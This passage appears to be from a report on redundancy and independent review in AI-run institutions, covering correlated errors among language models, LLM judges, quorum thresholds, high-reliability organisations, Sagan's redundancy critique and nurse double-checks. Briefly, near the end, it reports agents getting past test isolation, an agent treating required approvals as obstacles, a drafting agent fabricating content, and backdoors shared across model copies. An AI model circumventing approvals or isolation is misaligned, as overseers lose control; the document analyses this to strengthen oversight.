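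The newest models in the study included Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the researchers left out the largest models of the time. Kohli's panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may fail together more or less often than these did.

### Do better models err more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after allowing for a shared developer. An institution therefore can't simply wait for better models to make more varied mistakes. The study compared 349 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions, 71 on another, and 20 on a task of matching CVs to jobs. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked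 wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree whatever mistakes they make, so the researchers used a measure, CAPA, that adjusts for accuracy. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

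Part of this pattern could come from faulty answer keys. If a test's official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the correct one and be marked as making the same mistake. As models improve, such items make up a growing share of their remaining "errors". Nogueira and colleagues, who checked programs by running them, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The weaker models shared simple faults, such as writing programs that ran too slowly, which the strongest avoided. So whether errors converge as models improve may depend on the task. Kim's and Goel's teams tested models from about 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3 series, so neither result shows how the strongest current models behave.

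Convergence also needn't make an institution less safe. If a better model cuts misses from 10% to 2% while the shared portion, β, triples from 0.10 to 0.30, the floor β*m* falls from 1% to 0.6%. But if misses only halve, to 5%, the floor rises to 1.5%. An institution that upgrades all its reviewers to the same model should check both the miss rate and the shared portion.

Similarity matters most when one model marks another's work. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%. Across nine judges, models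 more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Shared errors also undermine second chances. An inventor whom one bank refuses can try another, but that helps only if the second bank judges differently. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the AI models, about 20% received none. Presumably any sensible employer would have turned some of them down, so the gap overstates the injustice. Still, an appeal to a second AI reviewer may help much less than it appears to.

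### When the majority loses to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models without internet access. The models included the newest in this group of studies, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did best, with 90.5% correct. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

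The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the panel included models that scored below 60% and a simple majority gives them the same weight as Gemini. The average model scored about 75%, so voting did improve on picking a model at random, but 15 independent models of that average accuracy would have reached about 98% by majority vote. An office also can't know which model is best until it has tested them on questions with known answers, so testing is a better first step than enlarging the panel. Nogueira and colleagues draw the same lesson for software. Their most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems, while the stronger of the two solved 98% alone.

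Giving every model a veto wouldn't solve the problem. All 15 were right on only 31% of the questions, so a rule that required every model to reach the right answer would have blocked more than two-thirds of the correct answers. Some of the shared failures came from missing information, since several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the researchers hadn't supplied or on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model without the document wouldn't help, but a single reviewer who had it might get the answer right.

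The correlation is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent votes. The result barely changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

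The figure of 0.77 exaggerates the models' shared failings, however, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, every good forecaster records a large error in the same direction, and replacing the reviewers could not prevent it. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. A government that asked all three whether a new programme would meet its deadline might get three overly optimistic forecasts.

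### Reviewers who see different things

Buying models from several developers helps, but less than one might hope. In the programming study, mixing models raised the benefit of a panel of five from 24% to 44% of what independent models would give. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers 0.39. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel fell from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Törnberg's advice to use different model families is sound, but having different suppliers is weak evidence that the models' mistakes are independent.

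Another approach is to give reviewers different information. In the hospital-bed purchase, the second agent could get the supplier's records from the authority that supposedly issued the certificate, instead of rereading the certificate. It could then catch a forgery even if both agents run on the same model.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that works on this principle. One AI agent drafts a text from source documents. A second, with access to the same sources, checks whether they support each claim. A third judges whether the argument is clear and complete but has no access to the sources, so it can't overlook a gap in the draft by filling in the missing evidence itself. The software enforces this restriction, whereas a human reviewer told not to look at something might look anyway.

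Across 474 small writing tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of its projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision and at a cost of 29 US cents each. Waites once gave it an impossible task, a literature review based only on raw search records. The drafting agent first invented content, but after five rounds of criticism it declined the task and proposed alternatives.

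These observations come from a working system with no comparison group, so they can't show that separating access caused the improvement. A single agent told to check its work five times might also have stopped making things up. All the agents came from one model family, Claude 4.5, and the 52% figure is the checking agent's own assessment. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The safest conclusion is that dividing access this way is practical and takes few resources, and that somebody should run a controlled experiment.

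### Checks that contain no AI

A check that doesn't use an AI model can avoid the blind spots of AI models altogether. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement in which software agents draw water, dig ore and carry loads. A separate program keeps a ledger of everything that has happened. It compares each attempted action with the actual state of the simulated world, regardless of what the agents believe, and either records the action or refuses it and gives a reason.

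The researchers then disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, shut agents down in the middle of tasks, replaced them with a commercial language model from DeepSeek, and fed them false information from a source they trusted. Output changed a great deal, and a single false belief led the trusting agents to make about 900 futile attempts per run. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of them. In every run, it kept a single agreed history and never accepted the same piece of work twice.

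Marsden and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. The ledger was also supposed to reject false claims that a job was finished, but all 2,581 of the language model's completion claims were true, so that protection went untested. They also didn't test a capable agent trying to get around the ledger, which is the case that matters most for safety. And the result comes from one artificial world whose rules its designers could write down completely. A ministry's software can use fixed rules to check that a supplier exists, that an invoice is new and that a payment fits the budget, but not to decide whether 400 beds are the right purchase.

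The same settlement has a tribunal, also run without a language model, that decides who caused a mine wall to collapse. In an early version, warnings about a wall didn't record the reading they had replaced, so the tribunal couldn't tell a sudden change from a long-standing problem. It blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. After the researchers added this history to the warnings, without changing the agents, it did so in 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

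When the researchers later removed the record from at least half of the warnings, wrongful blame rose about tenfold again. The tribunal still produced as many verdicts, just as decisively, and one routine indicator of its health improved. Managers who watch only how many cases a review system handles could miss such a failure.

More information could also do harm. When the physical evidence had disappeared, a tribunal that consulted the inhabitants' beliefs blamed the wrong party in 60 of 102 cases, while one without access to those beliefs left all 102 unexplained. The inhabitants had not seen the saboteurs, so they could offer only suspicions. When the researchers added a truthful eyewitness in a later experiment, consulting the inhabitants' beliefs produced correct names and no false ones. Another reviewer or data source helps when it brings evidence the others lack, but it can be worse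 than nothing if it only makes them sound more certain.

### Measuring shared errors

To set a voting threshold, an institution therefore needs to know how many reviewers can be wrong about the same thing. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) builds a theory around this number for panels of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems, such as giving an account power to alter live software. The agents on a panel can all be "honest", in the sense that each follows the voting procedure, signs its own vote and votes only once, and still approve something dangerous.

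They prove that no rule based only on counting approvals can guarantee a safe decision without a limit on how many reviewers err together or an outside way to check the answer. They also prove a version of the beta-factor floor. If one hidden cause can make enough reviewers approve the same bad action, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that cause, however many similar reviewers the panel adds.

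Their alternative begins with two measurements: the largest number of honest reviewers likely to approve the same bad action, and the largest number likely not to approve a good one in time because they wrongly refuse, abstain or respond late. Suppose a panel has nine reviewers and an attacker may control one. If up to four honest reviewers can make the same mistake, a bad action can collect five approvals with the attacker's vote, so the threshold must be at least six. If one honest reviewer may not approve a good action in time and the attacker withholds a vote, the action can count on only seven approvals, so the threshold should be six or seven.

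If seven honest reviewers can make the same mistake, a bad action can get eight approvals. The panel would have to require all nine to block it, but a good action is guaranteed only seven, so no threshold is both safe and workable. The institution then has to change its reviewers or find another kind of check. Kohli's panel was in this position for small risks, since all nine models gave the same wrong answer on 2.9% of items in the main test.

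A ministry that slips forged files into its reviewers' queue can estimate these numbers if it records which reviewers approve each file. Separate error rates aren't enough, because three reviewers who each miss 10% might miss the same files or entirely different ones. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of forgeries get past all three, the ministry needs to test about 300 forgeries and have none get through. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Tests like these can expose a bad panel with fairly few files, but it takes many more to show that a panel is good enough to prevent very rare disasters.

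Test files can also be easier than real cases. He and Yu warn that an average over ordinary cases may not hold when an adversary studies the reviewers and then chooses the case. A fraudster who can submit bids repeatedly needs to find only one kind of certificate that fools every reviewer. The measurements also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest that they expire after about 30 days, or immediately if someone changes a reviewer's model or the data sources it consults. Until new tests are complete, the panel would use a stricter threshold or send its decisions to people.

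## What dangerous industries show about redundancy in organizations

A ministry can measure its reviewers' current error rate by slipping forged files into their queue. That rate may change when another reviewer joins, because people adjust their work to the checks around them. Navies, nuclear plants and air traffic controllers have faced this problem for decades. Researchers who studied them disagreed about whether redundancy could make very dangerous work safe or would eventually cause accidents.

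### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s a group of researchers looked for organizations that did hazardous work with very few disasters. They chose air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organizations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report from their observations at sea that the carriers worked well, even though many of the crew were about 20 years old and nearly all of the crew moved on within about forty months.

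Aircraft carriers use redundancy to make landings safer. Cables across the deck catch each aircraft, and the crew must set four engines below deck to absorb the right speed and weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, two control stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything that sounds wrong. All four teams can make the same mistake only if the control tower gives them the wrong figure, so the Navy put further checks in the tower.

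By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, involving about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, a rate that Rochlin and colleagues estimated at roughly one in a million settings. But the Navy didn't record errors that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many the listeners caught.

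A ship has little room for spare people, so most of its redundancy comes from overlapping jobs. An aircraft carrier has only one combat centre, but someone elsewhere on board or in its escorts can do each of the centre's tasks. Most officers know several jobs besides their own. Some units also work below capacity so they can take over if another fails, a practice known as "stressing the survivor."

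Anyone on a Navy flight deck, down to the lowest rank, has a duty to halt flying at once if something looks dangerous, without asking a superior. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish people for being wrong and often congratulate them publicly for being right. The Navy accepts some unnecessary halts to avoid letting dangerous operations continue.

A duty to speak up doesn't guarantee that people will. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. Two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain had not done so, according to a patient-safety foundation's newsletter, APSF (2003).

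Air traffic controllers rely more on slack, keeping aircraft about five miles apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. On aircraft carriers, slack included weeks of training before each deployment. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose training was cut by two weeks to save money. The crew managed to finish training during a demanding exercise, but at visibly higher risk.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

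The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with someone who misses a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked in the apartment, the neighbour's car won't start and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but together they leave the person no way to get there.

Perrow blamed such accidents on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone has worked out what is happening. A system with both will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, although they may be rare.

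An extra safety device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) repeats one of Perrow's examples, the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

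Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, accept his criticism of redundancy but not his conclusion, because he considered no engineering remedy except redundancy. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material, simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts. A plug that fits only one socket, for example, prevents a wiring mistake without anyone having to check.

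Critics also object to high-reliability theory. Karlene Roberts defined a high-reliability organization as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Almost any dangerous business still in operation would pass that test. The organizations in the original studies were also fairly loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and a carrier in peacetime can send an aircraft elsewhere or cancel the day's flying. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who studied these organizations, wrote in 1991 that the staff had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations." The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved. A later chapter in *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered units such as flight operations, which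 may not represent the larger organizations around them.

These objections limit what an AI-run institution can borrow from the carriers. The carriers' cross-checks worked where people usually had time to act on a warning. The hospital-bed purchase used to take seven weeks, during which somebody might notice a forged certificate. Even if many agents read the file, the ministry has tightened the coupling if they finish the purchase in a morning and the supplier has the money by noon.

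### The bomber over Thule

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The arsenal was a favourable case for high-reliability theory, since the armed forces had discipline and money, and nobody wanted an accidental war. If that theory was right, serious near misses should have been rare and backups should have contained them. If Perrow was right, the archives should hold many strange failures, some of them caused by the backups. Sagan found many such failures and judged that the record favoured Perrow, even though no accidental war had happened.

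One chapter is about Thule, an air base in Greenland with a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with Thule, it couldn't tell whether the line had failed or the base had been attacked. So from 1961 the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check the base and report back. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) describes the aircraft as carrying four hydrogen bombs.

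The arrangement proved useful in its first year, when headquarters lost contact with its warning stations. The lines to the stations were supposed to run by independent routes, but according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, they all ran through one relay station in Colorado. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule then reached the station there by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

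On January 21, 1968, the backup failed when a fire broke out on the aircraft. Before take-off the spare pilot had put foam cushions next to a heating vent. Some hours later the crew were cold, so the spare pilot opened a valve that drew hot air from the engines, and the cushions caught fire. The crew emptied the extinguishers, lost electrical power and could no longer read their instruments through the smoke. They had hoped to land at Thule but had to bail out over the base, and one of the seven died. The empty aircraft turned round and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles away. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

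Sagan worried about what would have happened if the aircraft, which was sent to prevent a false alarm, had crashed on the radar station. Headquarters would have lost the station and the aircraft that was supposed to check on it at the same moment, much as it would in a Soviet attack, so the crash could have caused a very convincing false alarm.

Much of the reason for the flights had also gone before the crash. In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the airborne patrols, partly because the warning system was by then fully working. The generals objected and got a smaller programme instead. They kept a bomber over Thule without telling civilian officials, so those officials couldn't weigh the risks. The patrols stopped only after the crash.

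Defenders of redundancy can cite the 1961 event and critics the 1968 one, but two events can't settle whether the bomber made war less likely overall. Near misses in general are hard to interpret because each one shows both that something failed and that something else worked. Sagan's book explains how a backup can backfire much better than it establishes how often that happens.

### When more guards mean less security

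After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

The first is common-mode error, Sagan's name for a common-cause failure, and here the danger comes from the extra part itself. In Sagan's example, an aircraft engine can stop harmlessly if another still works, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine stops on 1% of flights, and each has a fatal fire on one flight in 10,000. With one engine, there are about 101 crashes per 10,000 flights. With two there are about 3, but with four there are about 4, because fires then cause nearly all the crashes. At a nuclear site, any new guard might work for the attackers, which is the equivalent of an engine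 fire.

The second is social shirking, in which checkers leave the work to one another, as agencies can in Ting's model. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly start from the idea that a checker's effort depends on how reliable the other checkers seem. People may also assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried.

In a well-known military case, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone while controllers in a radar plane watched the area. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. The second pilot also flew past and wasn't sure what they were, but reported only having them in sight, which the leader took as confirmation. The controllers had been in contact with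 the Black Hawks earlier that morning but didn't step in.

At least three sets of people could have stopped the attack, and each seems to have left the decision to someone else. Shirking was only one cause, though. The pilots' orders had led them to expect no friendly aircraft in the zone before they arrived, and the helicopters' electronic identification didn't register as friendly. The pilots shared a false belief, so a more diligent second pilot might have made the same mistake.

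Overcompensation is the tendency to take more risks when safety improves. For example, a site with more guards may take in more dangerous material. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates this with drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts. Seat belts still save lives, so faster driving evidently doesn't cancel all of their benefit.

Norman, a specialist in how people use technology, adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their job, for example by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. Norman also suspects shirking by the more than 100 people who reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. But careful reviewers could also have missed the switches if none of them looked at the right drawing.

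### How strong the effects are

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004). He agrees that guards affect one another's work, and adds that a plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours or check new recruits less thoroughly. But he argues that this shows only that managers must think carefully about how many guards they need, not that extra guards fail to help, which Sagan had not claimed.

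Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present at all times wherever one traitor could cause a disaster. It is also less vulnerable to a single traitor, who would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers but probably not among twenty.

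Much therefore depends on how fast individual effort falls as the force grows, and Bunn shows how sensitive the answer is. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. Bunn also tried a force in which a lone guard has only a 10% chance and each added guard raises everyone's chance by a fifth, at least until the force reaches ten. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the whole force has these chances of stopping the attack:

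| Guards | Lose 15 points each | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

On Sagan's assumption, two guards are the best force and six are useless. If the 15% loss is applied by multiplication instead of subtraction, five guards are best and a sixth does almost no harm. Bunn thinks multiplication is more plausible, since many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't see effort collapse after a handful of guards. Nobody had published data on how effort actually changes with the number of guards. Bunn proposed collecting some during the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage, although guards who know they are in a test are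 less likely to shirk.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and reported support for two of them. In the conference version, a site has eight guards and needs ten. Managers hire whenever security seems too low, but their perception of security lags months behind its actual level.

Hiring more guards backfired because of common-mode error. As the guard force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it, more infiltrators got in and security fell, so the managers hired even more guards. Shirking wasted money and made infiltration worse by increasing the number of recruits, but it did not cause a lasting fall in security by itself. Overcompensation alone didn't either, but it led managers to open new risky sites until they had used up their safety margin, after which infiltration could cause a lasting fall.

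The result for shirking depends heavily on how far a guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall as the force grows. In the simulation it falls to 55% and then stays there. Twelve guards are weaker than ten, but eighteen are slightly stronger, so a manager who keeps hiring always reaches the security target eventually. Sagan's illustration let effectiveness fall to zero, which guarantees the opposite result. Neither figure is a measurement, and the simulation is better evidence about how the mechanisms combine than about how strong they are. Its most practical finding is that security reached its target when managers expanded supervision along with the guard force.

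### When the staff are AI agents

None of this research involved AI agents, so applying it to them is mostly inference. Common-mode error should carry over most directly, because it depends on how an institution connects its parts rather than on anyone's motives. The studies in which AI models gave the same wrong answers are direct evidence for one form of it.

Insider threats probably work differently when AI models replace human guards. If each human guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, ten guards have nearly a 10% chance of including at least one, but the others can still resist. Ten copies of one AI model might have only a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault or backdoor, but if one copy has it, they all do. Requiring two guards to act together is therefore a good defence against a lone human traitor, but it offers almost no protection against a flaw shared by two copies of the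 same model.

An AI-run institution has one advantage over a nuclear site. A guard needs keys and a weapon, which a traitor can use against the site, but a reviewing agent may need only the power to refuse. If the ministry gives its third reviewer a veto and no power to pay, edit or approve alone, a compromised reviewer can block good contracts but can't push a bad one past the other two. The ministry still has to supervise its reviewers, and it can add agents much faster than it can add people who understand what those agents are doing.

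Social shirking depends most on human motivation. An AI agent doesn't get bored or hope to leave early, so the usual explanation for shirking doesn't apply. Something similar could still happen if an agent's instructions mention that other reviewers will check the file, or if the agent sees their approvals and treats them as evidence. A ministry could test the effect of such a mention by giving agents the same forged files with and without it. If it made a difference, the ministry could leave it out, which is much harder with human colleagues, who usually know about each other. The people who run the system can also shirk, for example by choosing a cheaper model for each reviewer because there are three of them.

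Overcompensation happens among the managers who decide how much risk to take on, even if the staff don't change, so it should carry over to any institution where people still set the limits. A minister who hears that three agents now read every contract may raise the sum the agents can approve without a person, or send them defence contracts too. The evidence even for human institutions is mostly anecdote and simulation, so nobody can say how much of the added safety such decisions would offset. A spending cap that managers can't raise just because they have added reviewers would limit the damage.

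AI agents may behave more like Norman's dedicated worker than like the shirker. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that treats a required approval as an obstacle could look for a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past their test isolation. This shows that agents can defeat a barrier, but one incident isn't enough to establish how common this is.

Carrier crews also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. When the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the carrier Carl Vinson, someone had to enter almost every detail of how the ship worked, which Rochlin and colleagues thought nearly impossible. Today's AI agents don't need every rule typed in, but they can't learn from a file what clerks never recorded. On a carrier, officers who know one another's jobs can take over when a unit fails. A ministry that has let its procurement clerks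 go would have nobody to take over if its AI supplier had an outage or its reviewers all turned out to share a fault.

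## Whether a human second reviewer adds safety

A ministry that keeps some of its procurement clerks could give one of them a veto over the AI agents' contracts. A person is unlikely to share all the agents' blind spots, so one clerk could add more safety than a fourth or fifth AI reviewer, but only if the clerk checks the contracts.

### What makes a person a separate check

A human reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system under review, enough time to use it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without suffering personal consequences. All of these become harder to provide when AI does most of the work.

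Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check in medicine as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. By that definition, an official who reads an agent's summary of a contract and approves the agent's recommendation hasn't checked anything, because the summary and the recommendation came from the same source. To check the recommendation, the official needs to see the bids themselves or, better still, the public register that shows whether the supplier exists.

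If a contract file takes 20 minutes to read properly, a ministry with a million contracts a year needs about 200 officials reading full-time. If it has only ten, they can spend just under a minute on each contract.

Clerks also learned to recognize a bad bid by handling bids. An official who only approves an AI system's work gets little of that practice, and a new recruit may get none. Managers may not notice the loss of skill for years, because the first reviewers in an automated office are usually people who used to do the job by hand.

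Even a routine refusal can be risky for an official, though much less so than refusing an unlawful order. In the procurement example with three vetoes, more than 99 in 100 of the blocked contracts were good ones, so a reviewer who refuses will usually be wrong. If managers count mistaken refusals or files per hour, reviewers will learn to sign. The Navy avoids this on its flight decks by not punishing people who halt flying by mistake. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets in public agencies can make it rational for officials to defer to the system instead of using their right to override it.

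### Two nurses and one syringe

Hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers can plant errors in a simulated case and count how many the nurses catch, so this check is one of the better-measured forms of human redundancy.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses worked through a simulated case containing a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Some pairs had to give insulin, which required a double check under hospital policy, and the others had to give midazolam, a sedative that required only one. In a 2026 simulation trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked both alone and in pairs. Each member of a pair had to check the medicine separately.

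| Planted errors | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose (2018) | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug (2018) | 54% | 100% |
| Various errors, all nurses (2026) | 66% | 78% |
| Various errors, nurses with under 5 years' experience (2026) | 73% | 67% |
| Various errors, more experienced nurses (2026) | 63% | 83% |

In the 2018 study, 7 of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose with a double check, against 2 of 22 without one, and chance could explain a difference between numbers this small. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care over insulin regardless of policy. Even with a double check, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose, so the procurement example's assumption that reviewers miss only 10% of bad contracts looks optimistic.

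The 2026 trial gives a better idea of what independence adds. Pairs would have caught about 89% of the errors if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. They achieved roughly half the possible gain. Only the experienced nurses clearly benefited. Nurses early in their careers caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which is direct evidence of the social shirking that Sagan warned about. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

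Evidence from real wards is weaker. Alain Koyama and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2018 and found 13 that measured either the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. None measured harm to patients. In the largest trial, which covered 129,234 doses in 1992, double-checking cut recorded errors from about 3.0 to 2.1 per thousand doses. But the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on every ward during the study, perhaps because the nurses knew their errors were being counted. A well-conducted observational study in Finland linked double checks to substantially fewer errors but couldn't establish that the checks caused the difference.

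In 2016, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required independent double checks for most medicines and told nurses in writing not to give each other the answer in advance. Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, only 36 got one, while for 92.5% one nurse "primed" the other, for example by naming the drug before asking a colleague to confirm it. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Many errors were minor, because the count includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Double-checking made no clear difference to the potentially serious errors either.

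The second nurses' time cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The nurses did so few independent checks that the study can't show whether such checks work. But it shows that a hospital can order an independent check, get more than 90% compliance with something that looks like one, and see no benefit.

Double-checking looked more useful when it was voluntary. Nurses asked for a second check on about a quarter of the doses that didn't require one, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the nurses' experience and whether they were multitasking. This may be because nurses ask when they have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for.

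How many errors a second reviewer catches seems to depend heavily on what they look for. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites a simulation in which second nurses with a checklist caught 15% of errors involving the wrong patient, but 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. It also cites two pharmacy studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors, far more than on most wards.

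The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) separates a person's own slips, such as an arithmetic error, from mistakes with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. A forged certificate is also an outside cause, so a human reviewer who sees only the certificate may add little, however conscientious. ISMP recommends a few double checks at the most dangerous steps and warns against using them in place of better equipment. It considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient.

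### Breast screening with fewer human readers

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the effect of having only one radiologist read most mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual system or to one in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

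*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final result on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

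| | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

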